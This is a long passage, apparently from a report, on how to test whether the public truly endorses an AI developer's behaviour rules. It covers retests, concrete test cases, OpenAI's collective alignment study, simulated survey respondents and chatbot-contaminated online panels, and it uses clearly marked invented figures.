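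Asking people to predict what the assistant would do can help show whether they switched answers because they learned something or because they had no opinion. If the people who switched now predict its behaviour more accurately than before, and the people who were only asked twice do not, learning is the more likely explanation. A third wave adds evidence, because people who learned something should mostly keep their new answer, while people without an opinion will change again about as often as they did between the first two waves.

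If the evidence suggests that people changed their answers because they learned more, the later answer is the better estimate of considered opinion, even if it is less favourable to the developer. The original 82% then reflects responses given before people understood the rule. If the evidence suggests that people's answers are unstable, neither wave measures endorsement, and the developer should report that many people have not formed a view instead of choosing the higher percentage.

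## Testing principles on concrete cases

A voter may understand a principle, approve of it in several wordings, and give the same answer months later, yet still reject what it requires in a particular case. The classic evidence comes from *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960), which used random samples of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers asked the voters whether they agreed with five general statements about democracy, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each statement.

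The interviewers asked about ten applications of these principles, and agreement did not reach 90% on any of them in either city. Voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity on six of the ten, including whether someone may give a speech against churches and religion. In Tallahassee, 42% would have barred Black candidates from running for mayor. Highly educated voters gave more consistent answers, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects. Since almost everyone had accepted the general statements, most people who rejected an application must also have accepted the principle behind it.

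These voters may have been less inconsistent than they look. Prothro and Grigg deduced the "correct" answers themselves, and conceded that there were good arguments for the positions they marked as undemocratic. They also thought that people who would deny a Communist the right to speak were reacting to communism rather than to free speech. *Procedural Norms and Tolerance* (Lawrence, 1976) criticised the early studies for not adequately measuring or controlling for people's general norms and their views on the issue at hand.

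The choice of cases matters too. According to *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, people can only tolerate groups or ideas they object to, but earlier surveys had asked everyone about groups that the investigators picked. A voter with nothing against Communists would easily pass a test about them, even if he wanted to silence another group. People can also reject a principle's application to a case because it conflicts with another value. *A Multiple Values Model of Political Tolerance* notes that researchers had rarely examined how people rank the values that compete with civil liberties. Someone who would stop a speech because she fears a riot may value free speech but rank safety higher.

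### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI started with cases rather than principles, unlike Prothro and Grigg, when it compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented user requests on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion.

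For every request, participants saw four answers. The researchers generated three to represent different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers according to the spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on rules about fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

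The 80% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If it refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would agree with participants 50% of the time. Knowing how often participants agreed with one another would also help, because no ranker can match all of them if they want different things.

### From disagreements to new rules

The researchers tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. The ranker then reranked the answers under the new wording, and the researchers kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The proposals the model made from large batches of conversations overlapped substantially with those it made from one conversation at a time.

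In the other version, a researcher read the preferences herself and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of rankings this way, but the researcher picked up things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, she inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

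OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and deferring or rejecting others. One adopted change concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, quotes the earlier text as allowing "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party, so the assistant may write a speech for a candidate.

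OpenAI kept its ban on persuasion aimed at particular people or groups. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate asks the assistant to change his view. The approved answer gives him information and general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him. According to OwnYourAI, many participants had favoured more tailored political content, and a large share had supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not adopt the first proposal, citing the danger of large-scale political targeting of individuals, or the second, citing the need for more research and product work.

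Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study and says its interpretation may not perfectly match what participants intended. It says that finding out would require asking people directly about each change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

### Why agreement with the ranker is not endorsement

OpenAI said that participants "largely agree with the Spec", but their agreement was with a model's ranking of some answers. Many different rules could produce the same ranking, as with the principles that Findeis and colleagues inferred from people's choices. If three of four answers lecture the user and the fourth is polite and balanced, a rule requiring neutrality and a rule requiring good manners would both put the fourth answer first. A participant who also puts it first may accept only one of those rules.

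The ranker may also have picked popular answers partly because they were the kind people like. OpenAI acknowledges that the underlying model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. To check for this, researchers could run the same model without the Model Spec, and again with some of the rules reversed. If agreement were 80% with the Model Spec and 77% without it (invented figures), the Model Spec would account for only three percentage points.

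The automated method kept the wording that best moved one model's rankings towards the crowd's, and OpenAI says that a different base model could give different results. People also might not approve of a clause even if it fits their choices well. The study is good evidence of which answers people prefer and where OpenAI's rules may need work, but it cannot show how many people would endorse the rules.

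### Asking people what makes an answer good

The criteria that participants rated reveal more about their reasons than the rankings do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria as a dataset in *CoVal*. After ranking the answers to a request, each participant rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

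One user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants wanted the answer to present arguments for and against, and did not want it to take a clear side. This seems to support the invented principle on contested political questions. But another criterion in the full dataset was to stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming, and the invented principle has no such exception.

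The shorter version of the dataset omits that exception. For each request, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to merge the criteria and keep up to four that were highly rated and compatible with one another. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. It gives a drafter a coherent list, but the full version is better for finding cases that will cause trouble.

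An answer's score under the full criteria depends on which of them it meets. Each criterion it meets contributes

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it).

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people rate a criterion +6 on average, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion seen only by the participant who wrote it, and rated +10, contributes 10. A high score therefore does not mean that many people wanted everything the answer did.

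Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of the pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. This figure is higher because individual differences partly cancel out in an average. The figure for individuals is more relevant to a claim about endorsement, since each person has to accept the rule for herself.

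*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes criteria for judging such images that researchers drew from discussions in community workshops. Labels based on these criteria matched participants' majority judgement for over 80% of the images shown in the workshops. The criteria also included details that model-written ones omitted, such as the black circular membrane on a mridangam, a type of drum. This suggests that people's reactions to concrete examples can yield usable rules, but it's weaker evidence that the rules work for examples the participants never saw.

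### Two cases for the invented principle

Suppose 1,000 people have considered the invented principle that the assistant should set out the main positions on a contested political question and recommend none, and 820 endorse it. They then read two answers that follow the principle.

In the first case, a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes. The assistant explains the main positions and leaves the choice to the user. In the second case, a user asks whether the last election was stolen. The claim of fraud is false, but several politicians keep repeating it. The assistant describes the claim and the evidence against it, but does not say which side is right. All the figures are invented.

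| | People | Share of those who endorse | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the principle | 820 | 100% | 82% |
| Endorse it and accept the answer on taxes | 690 | 84% | 69% |
| Endorse it and accept the answer on election fraud | 430 | 52% | 43% |

Thus 43% of the sample both endorse the principle and accept its harder consequence. Even fewer may accept both answers. At least

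690 + 430 − 820 = 300

people must do so, and at most 430 can, which puts the share between 30% and 43%. Organisers should count the overlap directly, since the developer is asking people to accept the same rule in both cases.

The 180 people who rejected the principle should see the two answers as well. If most of them accept both, they may have disliked the principle's wording more than the behaviour it describes.

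It would be too strict to demand that people accept every answer. With twelve cases and a 95% chance of accepting each one independently, only

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

would accept all twelve, even if every refusal were a slip. Organisers should therefore decide beforehand which cases a supporter must accept, and publish the results for the others separately.

### Choosing the cases

People who have not seen the draft should choose the cases, because anyone who knows the text may unknowingly pick situations it handles well. OpenAI's researchers selected their requests in advance and acknowledge that the selection shaped the feedback. Organisers could instead draw cases from real user questions, remarks made during deliberation and critics of the developer, and finalise the list before the drafters finish.

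A random sample of ordinary questions shows how often people accept what the principle requires in normal use. It will contain few hard cases, so organisers also need to select some. They should report the two sets separately, because mixing in enough easy questions can make any principle look good.

The tolerance research suggests choosing some cases separately for each participant. Before participants see the principle, organisers can ask each one which political position they find most repugnant, then build one of their cases around it. A committed monarchist, for instance, would read a fair account of the argument for abolishing the monarchy. If everyone reads about the same issue, some people will accept the answer only because they don't care about the subject.

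### When two principles conflict

People can endorse two principles without noticing that they conflict. Suppose the same constitution contains a second invented principle: "When a claim is false, the assistant says so." On the election question, an assistant following this principle tells the user that the fraud claim is false, while one following the political principle, at least on one reading, leaves him to decide. If people voted on each clause separately, both principles could get 80% support, and the result would not show which one people want the assistant to follow here.

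Real criteria conflict in the same way. In the dataset Hitzig and colleagues published, one user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under some criteria, the response should keep to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary, while under others it should discuss Islam and the effects on women. But a case can leave out such trade-offs. In OpenAI's study, for example, participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the assistant.

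The Model Spec settles many conflicts by ranking its rules. In OpenAI's own example, a user who asks for a mocking roast should generally get one, because the default rule against abuse ranks below a user's request. A plain list of principles has no such order. Organisers can show participants both principles and a case in which they favour different answers, then ask which one should prevail and whether it should always prevail. A constitution with 75 principles has

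75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775

pairs, too many to test. A model can search for requests on which two principles favour different answers, and people can check that the conflicts are real. The pairs that conflict most often, or with the most serious consequences, should come first.

### Checking what the principle requires

A verdict on a case is evidence about the principle only if readers agree on what the principle requires in that case. To check this, organisers can ask a separate group of readers what the assistant should do under the principle, as with rewordings. In an invented example, 47 of 50 readers expect the same answer on taxes, but only 28 do on the claim of a stolen election. The other 22 think that a false claim does not make a question "contested", so the assistant may simply say there was no fraud. The 390 people who endorsed the principle but rejected the answer on fraud may have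 objected to only one reading of it, and might have accepted the other.

The developer has to choose one reading of the principle before using the case as a test. It can make that reading clear by rewording the principle or attaching an example. The Model Spec includes short examples, often of difficult borderline cases, that usually pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. OpenAI compares the need for such guidance to a written constitution's need for case law. But an example that settles what a principle means is in effect part of the text, and people who voted before it was added have not voted on it.

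Half the participants should judge the cases before reading the principle, because people who have just endorsed it may accept its awkward implications to seem consistent.

### Letting people revise

When a principle conflicts with a participant's judgement about a case, the participant should be able to change either one. Philosophers use John Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" for this process of adjusting general beliefs and judgements about cases until they fit together. The 390 people in the invented example might reach the following result.

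| Choice after seeing the clash | People |
|---|---|
| Add an exception for claims that the evidence clearly refutes | 210 |
| Change the verdict and accept the answer | 90 |
| Withdraw support for the principle | 60 |
| Keep both and live with the inconsistency | 30 |

Now 430 + 90 = 520 people, or 52% of the sample, would accept the harder consequence of the original wording. But organisers must give the 430 who had already accepted it the same chance to reconsider, since otherwise the count can only rise. Some of them may decide they accepted it too quickly after hearing why others refused.

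The most popular choice here is to add an exception, which creates a new version of the principle. The 210 people who want the exception may disagree about what counts as clear evidence or who decides. Some of the 430 may oppose it because they don't trust a company to say which political claims are false. The amended principle therefore needs its own test cases and a vote among new people.

### Showing people the trained model

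So far participants have judged answers written to follow the principle. A model trained on the principle may answer differently. OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and never covers every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. Projects such as *SpecEval* (2025) try to measure how closely models follow their developers' published rules.

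Organisers should train a model on the principles and then let participants judge its answers, a step missing from Collective Constitutional AI. For some questions, participants can compare the model's answer with one a person wrote to follow the principle, without knowing which is which. If they accept the person's answer and reject the model's, the training is at fault. If they reject both, organisers should reconsider the principle or its wording.

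Using a model may also change people's views of a rule, because people can react more strongly to a description of a case than to the case itself. In Prothro and Grigg's survey in Tallahassee, 42% of respondents said they would bar Black candidates from running for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop him.

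### Which should yield

There is a good argument for following the verdict. People usually know more about what they want when they see an actual answer, and a principle's general wording can make its drawbacks hard to spot. A developer who held voters to the wording would impose a consequence that many of them had never noticed.

But principles also protect people from the majority's reaction to unpopular cases. Nobody today would read the Tallahassee result as a reason to add an exception to equal political rights. A verdict deserves less weight when it depends on who benefits. To test for this, organisers could randomly vary which party's supporters claim that the election was stolen and keep everything else the same. If participants accept the neutral answer when their own side makes the claim but reject it when their opponents do, their verdicts reflect partisanship and the principle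 should stay unchanged. If they reject it about equally often whichever side makes the claim, they object to neutrality about facts, and the principle probably needs the exception.

Participants can also overlook effects that appear only when an assistant gives the same kind of answer to millions of people. OpenAI notes that its participants judged individual requests and did not necessarily consider such effects, such as those of large-scale political targeting. Someone may reasonably want arguments tailored to himself but oppose a system that tailors them to every voter in the country. Organisers can test whether scale changes people's verdicts by describing one conversation to half the participants and ten million to the other half. If far fewer people accept the answer in the second version, public opinion gives the developer a reason to keep the stricter rule. If acceptance hardly changes,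 a developer who keeps the rule is relying on its own judgement of the risk.

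## Using simulated respondents in place of people

Votes, retests and deliberation all require participants, and each amended text requires new ones. Simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a person of a given description would, seem to provide substitutes in an afternoon.

### From a description to a vote

The organiser writes a short description of a person, such as a married 58-year-old Republican who rents a house in rural Ohio, and may add answers that a real person gave in an earlier survey. The model reads the description and the principle, then votes. The organiser repeats this with a thousand descriptions that together match the census and adds up the votes. Remesh's software infers missing votes from the ones participants have cast, but with this method no person has voted on the principle.

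If the model votes without further information, the total estimates raw opinion. If it reads a balanced briefing first, the total is meant to predict what people would think once informed. Organisers can also have several simulated respondents argue before voting, to try to simulate the deliberation itself. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For instance, it may have learned from old polls what Republicans think about immigration but be unable to predict how a briefing would change their minds.

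### Predicting raw opinion

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that a model given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, but a year later Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers misrepresented how much people differ. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these early studies and tests four newer models on questions from two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries.

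The study compared each model with a simple table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the American questions, the table matched a person's exact answer 58.9% of the time, and no model beat it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time when asked for a single answer. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the table needs real answers to the same question, which nobody has for a new principle. Still, it shows that a model's plausible answer in the voice of a particular person contains little information about that person.

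The models came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of voting yes. If a model gives each simulated respondent the most likely answer, the simulation will show 100% support. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found a similar pattern when it compared simulated Koreans with two national surveys. When asked whether family policy should put flexible work ahead of higher parental-leave payments, 61% of people and 100% of simulated respondents chose flexible work. Over eight questions, the six models tested were off by 23 to 31 points on average.

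Simulated respondents with the same demographics also answer too similarly. When the researchers used an original questionnaire with ranked choices, two simulated respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Richer descriptions may not solve this. In one dataset analysed in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the typical spread of simulated answers was about half the human spread, and on 28 questions the model gave the same answer for every simulated respondent.

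However, simulations can make the differences between groups much too large. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the answers from Chen and colleagues' models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research in which simulated members of a group sounded more like outsiders' expectations of the group than like its members. Exaggerated differences make simulated respondents a poor way to measure bridging support. If real support ranges from 68% to 76% across groups, a model that triples the gap around the same midpoint will put the lowest group at 60%. The model may also be wrong about which group is lowest, since the simulated Koreans matched the direction of real differences between groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

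A model may also have seen the results of old surveys in its training data, so accurate predictions of those results may come from memory. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before a survey of the Baltimore area began. They built a simulated version of each of 1,271 earlier respondents, using that person's traits and answers to 258 questions, and predicted the results of 22 new questions. The predicted averages put the questions in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71), and the median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some errors were large. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had.

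These are good results for an untested set of questions, but a developer with one principle to test would not know whether its question was typical or an outlier like the open-window question. Simulations seem safest on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, though the result fits the independent findings. Few polls have covered how a chatbot should handle a contested political question, so a question about the invented principle would be unfamiliar.

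Adding more simulated respondents does not improve accuracy much. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. More respondents reduce random error, but each new one has the same bias because it comes from the same model. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), even small or badly skewed samples of people were on average closer to the population's views than six language models were.

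Newer models are not reliably better. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris and colleagues found that moving to GPT-5 and adding information about each person sometimes reduced accuracy. The choice of model can also affect the result more than any real division of opinion does. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* simulated the South Korean panel on two unfinished nuclear reactors, and the share who wanted to resume construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. The real figure was 57%. A developer who could pick the model after seeing such results could choose whichever one showed the most support for its principles.

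### Predicting opinion after a briefing

Using simulated respondents to estimate considered opinion requires predicting how people's views change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 US registered voters. They gave simulated versions of the participants the briefing material and asked them the same questions before and after. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, across five questions about supporters of the opposing party. Positive numbers mean more hostility.

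| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

One model moved in the wrong direction, one hardly moved, and three moved five to seven times as far as people did. An overshoot that large could easily change whether a principle passes. If real deliberation would raise support from 62% to 64%, a model that exaggerated the shift sixfold would predict 74%.

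Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The respondents simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change among people who had deliberated about politics. Much of the apparent response to arguments may therefore come from having any text in the prompt.

The comparison is imperfect because the real participants also met in small groups and questioned experts, while the models mainly read a briefing. Hostility towards the other party is also a more emotional subject than most rules for chatbots. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to people on 12 of 47 policy questions, which are closer to the political principle. That is better than its record on hostility, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether the model will also move in the opposite direction to people on the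 developer's own principle.

### Simulating the discussion

Simulated discussions can look convincing even when the respondents' changes of mind mostly do not depend on hearing one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, groups of six simulated respondents answered one another's points, stayed respectful and gave reasons for both sides. Between 35% and 50% of them changed position over three rounds. But when the researchers hid the other messages, so that each respondent saw only its own, the groups ended in nearly the same place with five of the six models.

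The simulated South Korean panel shows how this can change a result. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 59.3% before the three-day session and 59.2% after it. With all six models, the simulated panel ended with a majority for halting construction. The researchers then gave each simulated respondent an argument against its position. When they presented the argument as the respondent's own previous message, 81% to 93% switched sides. With every model, fewer switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source, although a major purpose of deliberation is to learn from other participants. The real session also had expert presentations and moderators, which the simulation lacked.

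*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) made a closer comparison by replaying 100 recorded human discussions of the Wason task. In this logic puzzle, people see four cards and a rule, and decide which cards they must turn over to test the rule. Shao created one simulated participant for each real one and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The simulated groups then talked, and the same software scored both sets of groups for full consensus, meaning every member finished with the same answer.

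The share of human groups that reached full consensus depended on how Shao counted answers. About a fifth of the people never posted a message. The share was 24% when the software kept these silent members' last recorded answers, 52% when only submitted answers counted, and 57% when only members who had posted counted. Simulated participants almost never stayed silent, so a fair comparison has to allow for this difference. Shao made two such comparisons, using one DeepSeek model in chat and reasoning modes.

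| Comparison | Human groups in full consensus | Excess in chat mode | Excess in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which everyone posted | 51.1% | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
| 98 groups, submitted answers only | 52.0% | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |

Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but they agree closely, and the preregistered comparison showed a larger excess. The model's knowledge of the solution to a famous puzzle does not by itself explain why the simulated groups agreed. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of groups in the reasoning mode still reached full consensus, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

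This is only indirect evidence about rules for chatbots. Groups solving a logic puzzle have a reason to converge because one member can demonstrate the correct answer to the others, whereas two people can disagree about whether an assistant should recommend a party without either being mistaken. Simulations may even understate convergence on such questions. When Shao replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the students had. Five groups and 20 students are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a good reason not to estimate human consensus by subtracting 34 points from simulated consensus.

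### When related models draft, vote and judge

Errors are hardest to notice when copies of the same model write the principle, simulate the public, and judge the quality of the discussion. The copies may favour the same phrases and overlook the same objections, so their agreement can reflect shared training more than the merits of the principle. Models can also overrate their own work. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol rated the reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while models from two other companies rated it at 1.95 on average. The researchers therefore excluded GPT-6-sol as a judge.

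Picking the draft with the highest predicted support makes the problem worse. Suppose that real support for a developer's candidate drafts varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the model's errors in predicting it are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the same arithmetic as for content and wording, the best of 16 drafts will appear almost 9 points better than average, but only 9/25 of that gain, or about 3 points, is real. Fresh human voters would show a gain of about 3 points, but a fresh simulated sample from the same model would show the full 9 again, because it repeats the errors that led to the draft's selection.

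*Agora*, a tool for teaching people to find consensus, has a similar loop in which users write a policy, see its predicted support, and revise the text to raise it. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) interviewed 90 people and had a model predict from each transcript how far that person would support a policy. The predictions matched 82% of the interviewees' own stated positions on two policies. That may be accurate enough for a classroom, where the aim is to practise listening to other views. But the check covered only two fixed proposals, and the predictions may be less accurate for the many versions that users revised to raise predicted support. Generative social choice runs the same risk when one model both writes the statements and predicts their approval.

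Using another company's model to simulate the public should help somewhat, since its errors will not be identical to those of the model that drafted the principles. But the two models may have learned from much of the same text, and only comparing their answers with people's can show how much their errors overlap.

### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

Suppose that organisers have both a large simulated sample and a small random sample of people. They can build a simulated version of each of these people, compare its vote with the real one, and use the average difference to correct the large sample. With votes coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the corrected mean is

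(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

Here fⱼ is the vote of simulated respondent j in the large sample of N, yᵢ is the real vote of person i in the human sample of n, and fᵢ is the vote of that person's simulated version.

In an invented example, 84% of 10,000 simulated respondents support the political principle. Among 300 real people, 74% support it, but 86% of their simulated versions do. The corrected figure is

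84 + (74 − 86) = 72%.

The correction removes the model's average bias, whatever its cause, as long as the 300 people are a random sample of the same population and the model had no access to their votes. It does not correct the bias in a human sample that AI enthusiasts were more likely to join.

The remaining question is whether the simulated votes were worth having. The 95% margin of error is

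1.96 × √(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n),

where Var is the variance. The first term is tiny because N is large, so nearly everything depends on how well each simulated vote matches the real person's. Suppose that the two votes differ for 60 of the 300 people. The variance of the differences is then 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, hardly below the 0.192 for the human votes alone. The margin is 4.9 points with the simulated votes and 5.0 without them. A model that gets four out of five people right has saved almost nothing, because most people said yes and many of its correct answers were easy guesses.

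Organisers can do a little better by giving the simulated votes less weight. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n people provide as much information as

n / (1 − ρ²)

people would without the model, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated votes. In the example ρ is about 0.42, so the 300 people count as about 364. At the $6 to $8 per person that Konya and colleagues paid for recruitment, the 64 extra people would have cost $400 to $500.

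The saving is large only if the model predicts individuals well. If real and simulated votes differed for just 5% of people, equally often in each direction, the margin of error would fall to about 2.7 points, roughly what 1,000 people would give. Chen and colleagues' results suggest such close agreement is unlikely for questions of opinion. The method would be most valuable for deliberative polls, where each participant costs far more, but predicting how a particular person will vote after a weekend of discussion is probably even harder. Each new wording also needs its own human votes, because the model's bias may differ from one text to the next.

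### When the human panellists use chatbots

A developer can pay to survey real people and still get answers from a model. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract of a paper by Sean Westwood, who built a program that completes surveys by itself. He argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse several distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also concluded that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. Both the reply and the study have authors who work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, though an outside researcher called the study rigorous.

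How often survey participants use AI to help write their answers seems to depend heavily on where organisers recruit them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in total and found model-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found no participants using programs that operate the browser on their own. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not always improve the data.

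*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of a chatbot but did little better than chance against programs that answered a whole survey as one consistent invented person. These programs still left traces in their behaviour, and combining the traces improved detection. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed model-written ones, and about one in seven of those 44 had kept them in the data without special treatment.

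For a support figure, the first thing to establish is which answers the model supplied. A panellist who votes sincerely and then asks a chatbot to write her reasons has not changed the vote, though she may have put the model's arguments into the material for the next draft. If the model votes too, or if the panellist clicks through without reading, the measured support is

(1 − c)p + cq,

where c is the share of false respondents, p is real support and q is the share of false respondents who say yes.

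People who fake their answers tend to say yes, with or without AI. In a survey of 11,114 people from panels that anyone could join, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had, and 18% failed at least one trap. Probable AI text made up only 1% of the written answers, but the survey dates from November 2024, and Mercer warns that subtler cases may have escaped notice. If 18% of a developer's panel were false respondents and 95% of them voted yes, real support of 65% would appear as

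0.82 × 65 + 0.18 × 95 ≈ 70%,

enough to reach a 70% threshold.

False respondents may distort the results more in small groups, because they often claim to be young or Hispanic. Suppose 30% of a group's respondents were false and 95% of those endorsed a principle, while only 50% of the real members did. Measured support would be 63.5%, enough to pass a floor of 60%, and the principle could appear to have bridging support that it lacked. If a panellist uses a chatbot to answer, the chatbot may also come from the same family as the model that drafted the principle, so a vote counted as human can be partly simulated without anyone intending it.

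Screening respondents can help, but the effect depends on the method. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions. Removing those who failed a trap question cut this share to 1%. Keeping only those whom researchers could match to a voter register raised it to 12%, partly because honest people often declined to give their names. Organisers should set the screening rules before they see the votes.

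Selecting participants at random from postal addresses removes much of the incentive to cheat. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* estimates that someone running five automated accounts on open panels could earn $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 on Pew's own panel, where people can't sign themselves up or hold two accounts. Moderated video groups add some protection because participants have to appear and talk.

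### Finding objections and piloting questions

Simulated respondents are more useful for work that people will check afterwards. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the number of distinct reasons they gave nearly doubled during a debate. Organisers could use such debates to look for objections to the political principle before writing the briefing, then ask people with opposing views which objections they recognise and which are missing. The researchers consider this use more promising than simulating a public, but they had no data to test whether the arguments matched those of real people.

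There is better evidence for using simulated respondents to pilot survey questions. Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulations to decide which questions to include in a survey, while basing every estimate on human answers. If a simulation predicts that almost everyone will approve a clause, organisers might reword it to state its drawbacks more clearly. The polling company Gallup also sees a role for simulated respondents in refining and pre-testing questions, and promises never to present their answers as human.

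Organisers should not drop a clause from the ballot just because a simulation predicts no disagreement about it. Without extra training on earlier survey data, Bafna and colleagues' model could not reliably predict which questions would divide people. Simulated respondents are also more alike than real ones, so they may miss objections that only a few people would think of.

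## What a favourable result entitles a developer to claim

Suppose that the invented principle on contested political questions has done well at every stage. After deliberation, 76% of a fresh sample voted for it in plain wording, most of them gave the same answer three months later, and most accepted what it requires in the hard cases (all invented results). The developer announces: "The public has endorsed this rule, so our assistant follows it." That sentence merges three claims:

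- The people in the sample endorsed the text.
- The population would endorse it under the same conditions.
- The developer is therefore entitled to impose it.

Votes, retests and test cases support the claim about the sample because they record what those people did. The claim about the population is an inference, and it is only as reliable as the sampling and the deliberation. The claim about entitlement is moral and political, so even unanimous support in a perfect study would not establish it without a further argument about who may make rules for whom.

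### From the sample to the population

A body that deliberates as a single group provides less evidence about the population than its size suggests. By the formula for discussion groups given earlier, 160 people whose answers have a correlation of 0.05 after months together count as only about

160 / (1 + 159 × 0.05) ≈ 18

people questioned separately. One persuasive member or expert could have moved the whole room. A second panel with different members, organisers and speakers therefore adds more than extra seats on the first. If both panels end up near 76%, the result probably does not depend on who happened to be there.

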